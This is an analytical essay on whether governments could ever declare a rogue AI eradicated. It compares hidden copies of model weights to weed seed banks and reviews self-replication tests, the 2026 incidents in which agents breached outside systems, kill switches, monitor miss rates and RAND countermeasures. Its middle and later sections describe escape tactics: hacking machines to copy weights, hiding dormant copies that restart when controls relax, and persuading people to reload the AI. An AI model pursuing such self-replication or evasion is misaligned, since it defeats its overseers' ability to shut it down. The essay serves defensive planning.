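The UK government's AI Security Institute breaks self-replication into skills: obtaining the weights, obtaining computing power, installing a copy on it, and keeping that copy running. Its tests include buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks that financial services require. On 11 of these tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

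These are separate, simplified tasks, and a real attempt would have to complete several in a row without anyone noticing. If four independent steps each had a 60% chance of success, the whole sequence would succeed only 13% of the time. The models did best at getting money and computing power and worst at installing copies and keeping access to the machines. The institute therefore judged that the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and had seen no evidence of a model trying to replicate spontaneously.

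That judgement is more reassuring about running copies than about stored ones. A running copy needs continued access to a machine, and maintaining that access was one of the steps the models were worst at. Storing a copy for later requires the weights and some storage space, but no lasting supply of computing power.

In May 2026, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risks, ran tests in which it told agents to break into vulnerable computers, copy a model's weights and supporting software onto them, and start the copy. The larger Qwen model succeeded in 6% to 19% of attempts, and the smaller one succeeded in 33% using a single A100, a chip first sold in 2020. A successful copy could then attack another machine and repeat the process.

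Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 33%, but they were copying Qwen's weights instead of their own. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* explains that both models run on their developers' servers and have no access to their own weights. An agent built on such a model would also have to obtain its weights, which Palisade's test did not measure. The Decoder reports a success rate of about 5% for Opus 4, from May 2025, so Anthropic's models became much better at the rest of the task within a year.

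Min (2026) reports in *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* that the researchers called autonomous self-replication "no longer hypothetical". This is a fair description of the ability itself under test conditions. But the agents were following instructions on an isolated network, so the study does not show that a model would try this unprompted or that it would succeed against well-defended computers.

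Other commentators were less alarmed. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* treats the result mainly as a sign of how AI hacking tools are developing. It also cites a September 2025 study, which argued that the ability to copy itself does not make an agent dangerous, and that its objectives, autonomy and access to tools matter far more. This is a good argument about the harm a new copy would do, but it matters less for elimination, because anyone trying to remove a dangerous system has to find all of its copies, including those that have done nothing yet.

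No model is publicly known to have copied its own weights out of its developer's control and survived. This is fairly good evidence that no such copies are running, since a running copy needs computing power that somebody owns and pays for. It is only weak evidence that no copies are stored somewhere, because nobody would be likely to notice them.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), a commentary from US Rep. Lieu's office, says that the agents roamed the internet unchecked for four days and used exposed logins to get into at least four publicly available services. It also mentions a similar case at Anthropic, which disclosed in July that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured security tests.

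An AI agent can escape its controls without its weights moving anywhere. It can attack a distant computer while its weights stay on the developer's servers, much as a human hacker can do it from home. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes agents that escaped their intended controls and worked together to compromise Hugging Face's systems. It does not report that any weights left OpenAI, and none are known to have left Anthropic.

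This made the incidents much easier to end than a true escape would have been. As long as the only copy of a model is on its developer's servers, the developer can stop every agent that uses it by shutting those servers down. If there were a copy elsewhere, the developer would first have to find it.

The incidents are still relevant because agents that can break into other organisations' computers have one of the skills they would need to put copies there. The agents also went unstopped for days. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

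### Kill switches for running systems

Axios describes several systems for stopping rogue agents, most of which act on running copies. At OpenAI, an AI monitor reads an agent's written reasoning and alerts staff if the agent seems to be doing something dangerous. Staff must then pause the agent unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. The software company MuleSoft sells a product that blocks the credentials an agent needs for its work. Neither measure would affect weights stored on a disconnected drive, because they produce no reasoning to monitor and use no credentials.

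Even running agents can be hard to catch. Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. Axios reports that the monitoring caught half of them, which seems to mean that it caught each of those 20 at least once. It missed the other 20 every time. Of the 20 it caught, it detected eight in all ten runs and 12 in between one and nine runs, so it caught between 23% and 47% of all 400 runs.

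A 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, comes closer to dealing with stored copies. It calls for AI chips that work only with a valid licence. The chips would leave a stored file intact but could prevent anyone from running it without authorisation, much as keeping host plants off a field stops broomrape from growing while its seed stays alive. The think tank says that existing versions of the technology would need to be made harder to bypass, and that countries would have to cooperate so that every cutting-edge chip included it.

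Licensing new chips would also not affect the A100s that people already own, and Palisade's smaller Qwen model ran on just one. At least until the old chips wear out, licensing would work better against very large models, which need many chips at once.

### Countermeasures against a rogue AI that has spread

In November 2024 METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, by Clymer, Wijk and Barnes. It considers whether rogue agents could earn money, buy computing power and avoid shutdown by spreading across many hidden groups of machines, and finds no decisive barrier to this. The analysis predates the agents of 2026 and is mostly about running copies, which have to keep paying for computing power. Stored copies would make a population of rogue agents harder to eliminate, because it could restart from them after losing every running machine.

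*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines what the United States could do about an AI that had spread around the world and threatened catastrophe. Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, chose three options that might have global reach and that the country might be able to carry out quickly and alone.

One option is to detonate nuclear weapons in space, which would create an electromagnetic pulse that induces damaging voltages in electronics on the ground. The peak field is about 50,000 volts per metre, enough to put 500 volts across a conductor one centimetre long. A windowless building with metal siding would reduce the field tenfold, which would lower that voltage to 50 volts.

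Vermeer notes that the damage also depends on whether a device is powered when the pulse hits and how long its cables are. He does not discuss unplugged drives, but a drive with no power and no cables would be among the devices least likely to be damaged, especially in a metal box. He warns that an AI might recover from backed-up systems after the pulse, in which case people would have crippled their own infrastructure for little gain.

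Covering enough area is also difficult. Each detonation produces a strong field over about 100,000 square kilometres, so Vermeer estimates that covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 weapons. That might be enough to hit data centres whose locations are known. But a hidden drive could be anywhere, and covering all the world's land at the same rate would take about 1,500 weapons. Other nuclear powers could mistake even one detonation for the start of a war.

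A less destructive option is to shut down the internet by disrupting either the system that routes traffic between networks or the one that turns website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the 12 organisations that run the central name servers are American, so the naming system might be easier to disrupt. But other computers keep copies of the address records, so most lookups would still work for about a day, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Physically disconnecting the network would mean disabling more than 1,000 exchange points and about 600 undersea cables, plus private links and satellites.

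Vermeer says that disrupting the routing system "would contain, but not eradicate" a rogue AI, and he concludes the same about the other methods. An internet shutdown would slow the spread of copies, though people could still carry drives by hand. It would not affect a copy already in storage. Hospitals, banks and power companies all need the internet, so governments would have to restore it fairly soon, and the stored copy would only have to last until then.

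The remaining option is to use specialised AI tools against the rogue AI. Vermeer describes two kinds, neither of which exists yet. "Digital vermin" would be self-copying programs that spread through computer networks and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs. They would not affect a stored copy, which uses no computing power. A "hunter/killer" AI would search infected machines and delete the rogue AI from them. It could run on whole data centres while the rogue AI had only stolen capacity, but to compete it might need so much independence that people could lose control of it too.

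Vermeer thinks such tools are more likely to work than the other options, though he calls them highly speculative. A hunter/killer AI could delete a stored copy only if the drive was connected to a machine the AI could reach. If the drive was unplugged, the AI would have to be still running and under human control whenever someone plugged the drive back in.

Vermeer also suggests combining the options, with AI tools first, an internet shutdown to limit further spread, and an electromagnetic pulse only as a last resort. An unplugged drive in a cupboard could well survive all three, and people would then have fewer working computers to help find it.

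## Whether a monitoring period could work for a rogue AI

Suppose governments shut down every copy of a rogue AI they could find, then saw no sign of it for ten years. Under the Queensland programme's rules, a paddock with ten clean years after release counts as free of witchweed. The same record would be much weaker evidence that no stored copy of the AI remained.

### Seeds and files compared

| | Weed seed | Stored weights |
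|---|---|---|
| Loss while dormant | From about 2% a year (American dragonhead) to perhaps 95% (kochia) | Almost none if someone maintains the copies |
| What ends dormancy | Warmth, moisture, light or a host's chemicals | A person or a running program that loads the file |
| Effect of activation on the dormant stage | Uses up the seed | Leaves the file in place |
| Visibility while dormant | Only to someone who samples the soil | Only to someone who searches the drive |
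| Visibility once active | Usually a plant above ground within weeks or months | Uses chips and power, but may hide |
| Time from activation to new dormant copies | About three weeks from emergence (witchweed) to four years (miconia) | Probably hours |
| New dormant copies at will | Impossible until the plant matures | Possible wherever the AI can save a file |

When a seed germinates, there is one fewer seed in the soil, so a crew that kills the seedling has made progress. Loading an AI's weights copies them into a machine's memory and leaves the stored file in place, so officials could shut down the same AI repeatedly without reducing the number of stored copies.

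A weed programme also has the advantage of a defined area. Queensland can be free of witchweed while the Carolinas still have it, because an ocean and a quarantine service make the weed unlikely to return. A country that had deleted every copy of a rogue AI could receive a new one over the internet the same day. Eradication would therefore have to cover every computer and drive in the world, or at least every one that might someday connect to a network.

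Other writers have compared AI to invasive species, but none seems to have considered a monitoring period. The World Economic Forum's *AI weeds* (2018) describes a scenario in which general-purpose algorithms gain the ability to hide and copy themselves, then spread out of control. Stone and Stone, in *Python Hunting*, ask how Florida's campaign against Burmese pythons could inform the law on abandoned robots and driverless taxis. The pythons, which pet owners probably released into the Everglades, have nothing like a seed bank, and the taxis don't either.

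The closest comparison is in *Environments for killing AIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong. It describes a scenario in which governments cut the power and restart every computer from a disc of "AI seed eradication software" before reconnecting the internet. The plan fails because some people reinstall their saved games from infected memory sticks. "Seed" probably has its usual meaning among AI writers, a small program that can grow into a more capable one, but the memory sticks work like a seed bank.

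### Why a clean year counts for less

Each year that surveys find nothing lowers the risk from a seed bank in two ways. Some of the seeds die or germinate during the year, and the survey results make it less likely that any are left. AI weights don't decay if somebody maintains the file, so only the survey results lower the risk.

The stopping calculation adapted earlier from the work of Regan and colleagues gives a sense of how much this matters. In that calculation, s is the chance that the seed bank survives a given year, d is the chance that a survey detects it that year, and an escape costs as much as K surveys. A maintained file has an s of 1, so the best number of clean yearly surveys becomes

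n = ln(K × −ln(1 − d)) ÷ (−ln(1 − d))

With K at 1,000 and d at 0.5, this is ln(693) ÷ 0.693, or about 9.4 years. With d at 0.05, it is ln(51.3) ÷ 0.0513, or about 77 years.

| Chance of detection each year (d) | Seed bank (s = 0.7) | Maintained file (s = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.6 years | 9.4 years |
| 0.05 | 14.7 years | 77 years |
| 0.01 | 16.1 years | 230 years |
| 0 | 16.5 years | No answer |

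All of these inputs are invented. Nobody has measured the chance of detecting a hidden AI, and a catastrophe could cost far more than 1,000 surveys. If it cost as much as a million, the monitoring period for the file would be 19 years at a d of 0.5 and 211 years at 0.05. The table is useful for comparing its columns. It hardly matters that the file does not decay when detection is good, but when detection is poor, most of the reduction in risk from a seed bank comes from seeds dying, which has no equivalent for the file.

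If d is zero, searchers learn nothing from surveys. The wait for the seed bank still ends after 16.5 years (if a year of waiting costs as much as a survey) because the seeds keep dying, but no length of monitoring would help against the file.

As d falls below 0.01, the best monitoring period for the file rises to about 370 years, then drops, reaching zero when d is about 0.001. At that point a survey costs as much as the harm it can be expected to prevent, so it makes no financial sense to look, even though the file would be as dangerous as ever.

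Applying the formula to a file raises a more serious problem. The formula assumes that the seed bank is certainly alive at the start. A seed bank that was alive ten years ago may have died since, and clean surveys are evidence that it has. Because a maintained file cannot have died, officials who know that someone has a copy will still know this after 77 clean years, and will only have failed to find it.

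Clean surveys are therefore evidence that the AI is gone only if officials were initially unsure whether anyone had stored a copy. Suppose they put the chance of a stored copy at 50% and keep looking as long as the next survey costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent. They should then stop after 9 clean years if d is 0.5 and after 76 if d is 0.05, almost the same as before. If they start out 99% sure that a copy exists, they should stop after 16 and 166 clean years, respectively.

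Methods based on past sightings do not solve this. *Using sighting records to declare eradication of an invasive species* avoids estimating d, but it relies on a species continuing to produce sightings for as long as it is present. A file that nobody loads can be present for decades without being sighted.

### A copy that waits until the search is over

A rogue AI, unlike a weed, might time its return to avoid surveys. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, sets out how governments could respond to an AI that had escaped human control, and he treats dormant copies as a serious obstacle. His plan starts with containment, depriving the AI of the data centres, networks, power, factories and robots it depends on. If the AI survives this, either confined or dormant, governments have to remove it completely before they lift containment, or they would be roughly back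 where they started.

In one of his scenarios, the AI hides copies of its weights before it is contained, along with a small program that monitors the news. When the program finds signs that governments are relaxing their controls, it restarts the AI. The restarted copy might run very slowly, but it would know how the first attempt had failed.

A monitoring period would be useless against a copy that waited for officials to declare success, because it would show no activity to detect before then. Extending the period from ten years to fifty would only delay the copy's return. South Australia's broomrape programme had a milder version of this problem, because living seed could go unnoticed until quarantine ended and farmers let host plants grow again.

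A weakness of this scenario, though, is that the small program has to keep running. It needs a device with power and a connection, and someone who examined that device could find it. People also replace their phones and computers every few years, so the copy would probably not last long unless something kept renewing it, and the renewals would create more activity to detect. A copy on an unplugged drive avoids these problems but cannot respond to the news, so the AI would have to choose between copies that are very hard to find and copies that can restart without human help.

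Containment would also do too much harm to keep up for long. Gruetzemacher's most severe measures include shutting down power and production, and he expects that the resulting loss of food, water and medical supplies could affect billions of people. Suppose a year of containment does a tenth as much harm as an escape, so that K is 10 instead of 1,000. The formula then gives a wait of less than three years if d is 0.5 and no wait if d is 0.05. Governments would probably reopen their networks long before they had good evidence that the AI was gone.

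### How often anyone would have to look

How often crews have to search depends on how quickly a new plant can shed seed, so they must look for witchweed every week or two but for miconia only every two or three years.

For an AI, the equivalent is the time a newly started copy needs to store another copy elsewhere. At one gigabit per second, a one-terabyte model transfers in a little over two hours and a 27-gigabyte model in under four minutes. The AI would also need access to another machine, which could take longer than the transfer. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), which reports Palisade Research's tests, describes copies that gained this access by themselves. Hours therefore seem a reasonable guess for a capable system, though it might need days against well-defended computers or fail altogether.

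Yearly or even weekly surveys would be far too slow. Monitoring would have to be continuous, so in practice other software would have to do it, and people would have to respond just as quickly. OpenAI's staff have 30 minutes to check an alarm before they must pause an agent. That is short enough to interrupt the transfer of a terabyte, but a 27-gigabyte model could be sent out eight times. No weights are known to have left OpenAI in July 2026, but its agents went unstopped for four days, which was long enough to send out 43 copies of a one-terabyte model, one after another.

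Missing a running copy would also set the search back further than missing a plant. If a witchweed plant sheds seed, the crew knows roughly where most of it fell, and can fumigate that spot and restart the count for one paddock. New copies of an AI could be in any country, so officials who had been almost sure that none were left would have to start again everywhere, unless they could show that the running copy had not stored other copies.

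This also limits how useful d is as a single yearly figure, because d combines the chance that a stored copy runs at all in a given year with the chance that someone notices when it does. A rarely loaded copy is less dangerous in any one year but takes longer to rule out. If a copy has a 5% chance of being loaded each year, d cannot exceed 0.05 even with perfect monitoring of running systems, and the formula gives 77 years or more.

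### Reasons for optimism

A file cannot start itself, which is probably the best reason to think that stored copies are less of a problem than a seed bank. A drive that nobody plugs in does no harm, however long it lasts, and many people who held a copy of a dangerous AI would presumably want to destroy it.

*You can't just unplug superintelligence just as you can't*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that an AI could persuade people to restore it after a shutdown. It might convince a curious hobbyist to run its code again, or assure an administrator that it was safe. But once an AI has stopped running, it can persuade people only through what it said beforehand, messages it left behind, or another copy that is still running. The post's stronger argument is that people have kept spreading computer viruses by opening attachments they had been warned about. If enough people have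 copies of an AI, someone might well load one out of curiosity, carelessness or malice.

The risk is lower because a person has to load the stored copy, but it does not shrink with time. If there is a 1% chance each year that someone loads a copy, the chance is still 1% in year 50, as long as the file is readable and people are equally tempted to load it. Officials therefore have no date after which they can assume the danger has passed.

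Loss and deletion give stored weights something like a seed's natural lifespan. People clear out old files and lose passwords, and drives fail. At the 5% yearly failure rate assumed earlier for neglected drives, the chance that a single drive is still readable would take about 90 years to fall to 1%. With ten drives in separate places, the chance that any of them is readable would take about 135 years to fall that far. Surveys would shorten the wait. With s at 0.95 and d at 0.05, the best monitoring period is 45 years, compared with 77 for a maintained file. Copies would disappear faster if people also deleted them.

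The copies that survive longest would be the ones somebody looks after. Suppose there are 100 copies. Ninety are neglected and disappear at 20% a year, while the keepers of the other ten replace every damaged drive. In the first year, 18 copies are lost. Extending that rate would predict one remaining copy after 23 years, but there would still be at least ten. Forecasts for seed banks can go wrong in a similar way when the frailer seeds die first, although even the hardiest seeds die eventually.

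Another reason for optimism is that a running AI needs chips and power, and governments could make these easier to trace. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want states to reliably track high-end AI chips by monitoring shipments and inventories and adding features that report a chip's location. They mainly want to keep chips away from terrorists and hostile states, but the same records would help in a search for a rogue AI. They consider adding location features a fairly well-defined technical task. They expect it to be much messier to verify that owners have decommissioned obsolete chips, which matters here because a small model can run on just one old chip.

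Better tracking would raise d, at least for copies that run, but it would not remove stored copies. It might also fail against a capable AI. *Can we just pull the plug?*, part of the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI more intelligent than people would have good reason to hide its plans until nobody could stop it. It might run much smaller and more efficient copies on stolen computers. This is speculation about systems that may not exist yet, but in Anthropic's tests of its own monitoring, half of the simulated attacks escaped detection every time.

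Finally, an old model may become less dangerous each year. A system that was dangerous in 2026 might be easy to defeat in 2046, when defenders would have far more capable AI. This does not remove the file, so it would not affect a rule that waits until the chance that a copy exists is only 1%. But in a calculation of costs, falling harm has the same effect as dying seeds. If the damage from an escape shrinks by 30% a year, the formula for a maintained file becomes identical to the one for a seed bank with s at 0.7, and the best monitoring period at a d of 0.05 falls from 77 years to 14.7.

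So a monitoring period could make sense if it lasted until the AI was no longer worth worrying about. But the potential harm might not fall that quickly. Defences against some threats improve slowly, and if a model could help someone make a biological weapon in 2026, it could probably still do so decades later. The argument also depends on AI continuing to improve. After a disaster bad enough to justify a worldwide search, governments might halt AI development, and the stored copy could still be among the most capable systems.

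### Making stored copies show themselves

Witchweed crews use ethylene to make dormant seeds germinate, but nothing comparable would work on an unplugged drive, which responds to no signal.

Officials might be able to use a false signal to draw out copies that are waiting for a real one. They could appear to relax their controls in one part of the network while watching it closely, in the hope that any hidden program would restart its AI there. Gruetzemacher makes a related suggestion, to bring computers back in a "safe mode" for diagnostics until officials can verify that the threat is gone. This resembles the rows of corn that Queensland's crews planted among the soybean so that surviving witchweed would come up where they could see it.

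Witchweed seeds germinate in response to ethylene even when no host root is present, but an AI that had anticipated a staged reopening could have set its program to wait for a signal that is harder to fake. Luring out a copy would also be less useful than triggering a seed, because it would reveal one hiding place without reducing the number of copies elsewhere.

Direct testing has a closer counterpart, since officials could search drives for the file. A checksum identifies an exact copy of a known file almost with certainty, which is easier than working out whether a nematode egg is alive. But the checksum changes if someone encrypts the file or alters a single number in it. And as with soil samples, the result covers only the places searched. If officials could search 99% of the world's storage, and 100 copies were scattered at random, there would be a 63% chance that at least one was in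 the remaining 1%. The chance would be higher in practice, because people who wanted to keep a copy would store it where officials couldn't search.

Vermeer's hunter/killer AI could carry out such a search, though nobody has built one. Gruetzemacher thinks it would be more useful for removing an AI that governments have already contained than during the emergency itself, because other measures could cut off power or computing faster. A system that has to get into every connected machine could well need months, and many of those machines would be switched off during containment.

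Establishing whether a copy ever left may be more practical. A developer that records all the data leaving its servers might be able to show that nothing as large as the weights went out. In the earlier calculation, if this reduced the chance that a copy existed from 50% to 1%, the best monitoring period at a d of 0.5 would fall from nine years to three. Western Australia's kochia programme used the seed merchant's sales records in a similar way, although two unreported plots still turned up later. An AI developer's records could also be unreliable, since a system capable of breaking into other companies' computers might be able to alter them. Records also don't help with models whose weights the developer has already published.

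### Declaring a rogue AI gone

Nobody seems to have published a test for when to declare a rogue AI gone. Gruetzemacher would keep severe measures against a hostile AI in place until officials have verified that they have neutralised it, but his framework doesn't cover how to verify this. It also leaves out international coordination, though he accepts that no single country could handle a major incident without other countries' cooperation or violating their sovereignty. Vermeer proposes no test either. He points out that after an internet shutdown, people would have to organise the eradication without the internet, and the same would be true of any surveys that followed.

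The lack of a test is less surprising given how little agreement there is about earlier stages. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds no clear thresholds even for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Axios reports that researchers do not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. Weed programmes that put off planning how to confirm eradication often found that their monitoring periods were too short. This suggests planning now how to confirm a rogue AI's removal, even though it may seem premature.

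Gruetzemacher considers it certain that leaving some or all of the containment measures in place indefinitely would work. Governments could also replace the network and computing equipment, which he thinks would give nearly complete confidence. He doubts that anyone would do this unless the damage was already close to threatening human survival. The replacement would also have to include old drives that people had forgotten they owned.

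A less drastic form of indefinite containment would be to restore normal life and keep monitoring permanently. Officials would watch for running copies and try to stop each one before it could spread, much as New York's potato growers keep the golden nematode at low numbers without expecting to eliminate it. Officials would never declare the AI gone, so they would not have to decide when the last copy had disappeared. This avoids the problem that a stored file has no natural lifespan.

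A monitoring period would work only if it caught nearly every new copy within hours. With one restart a year and a 95% chance of catching each in time, there would be a 40% chance of at least one failure within ten years. Using software would avoid the discouragement that some of New Zealand's field staff felt while searching. But permanent monitoring would need permanent funding, and governments might doubt its value in years when it found nothing.
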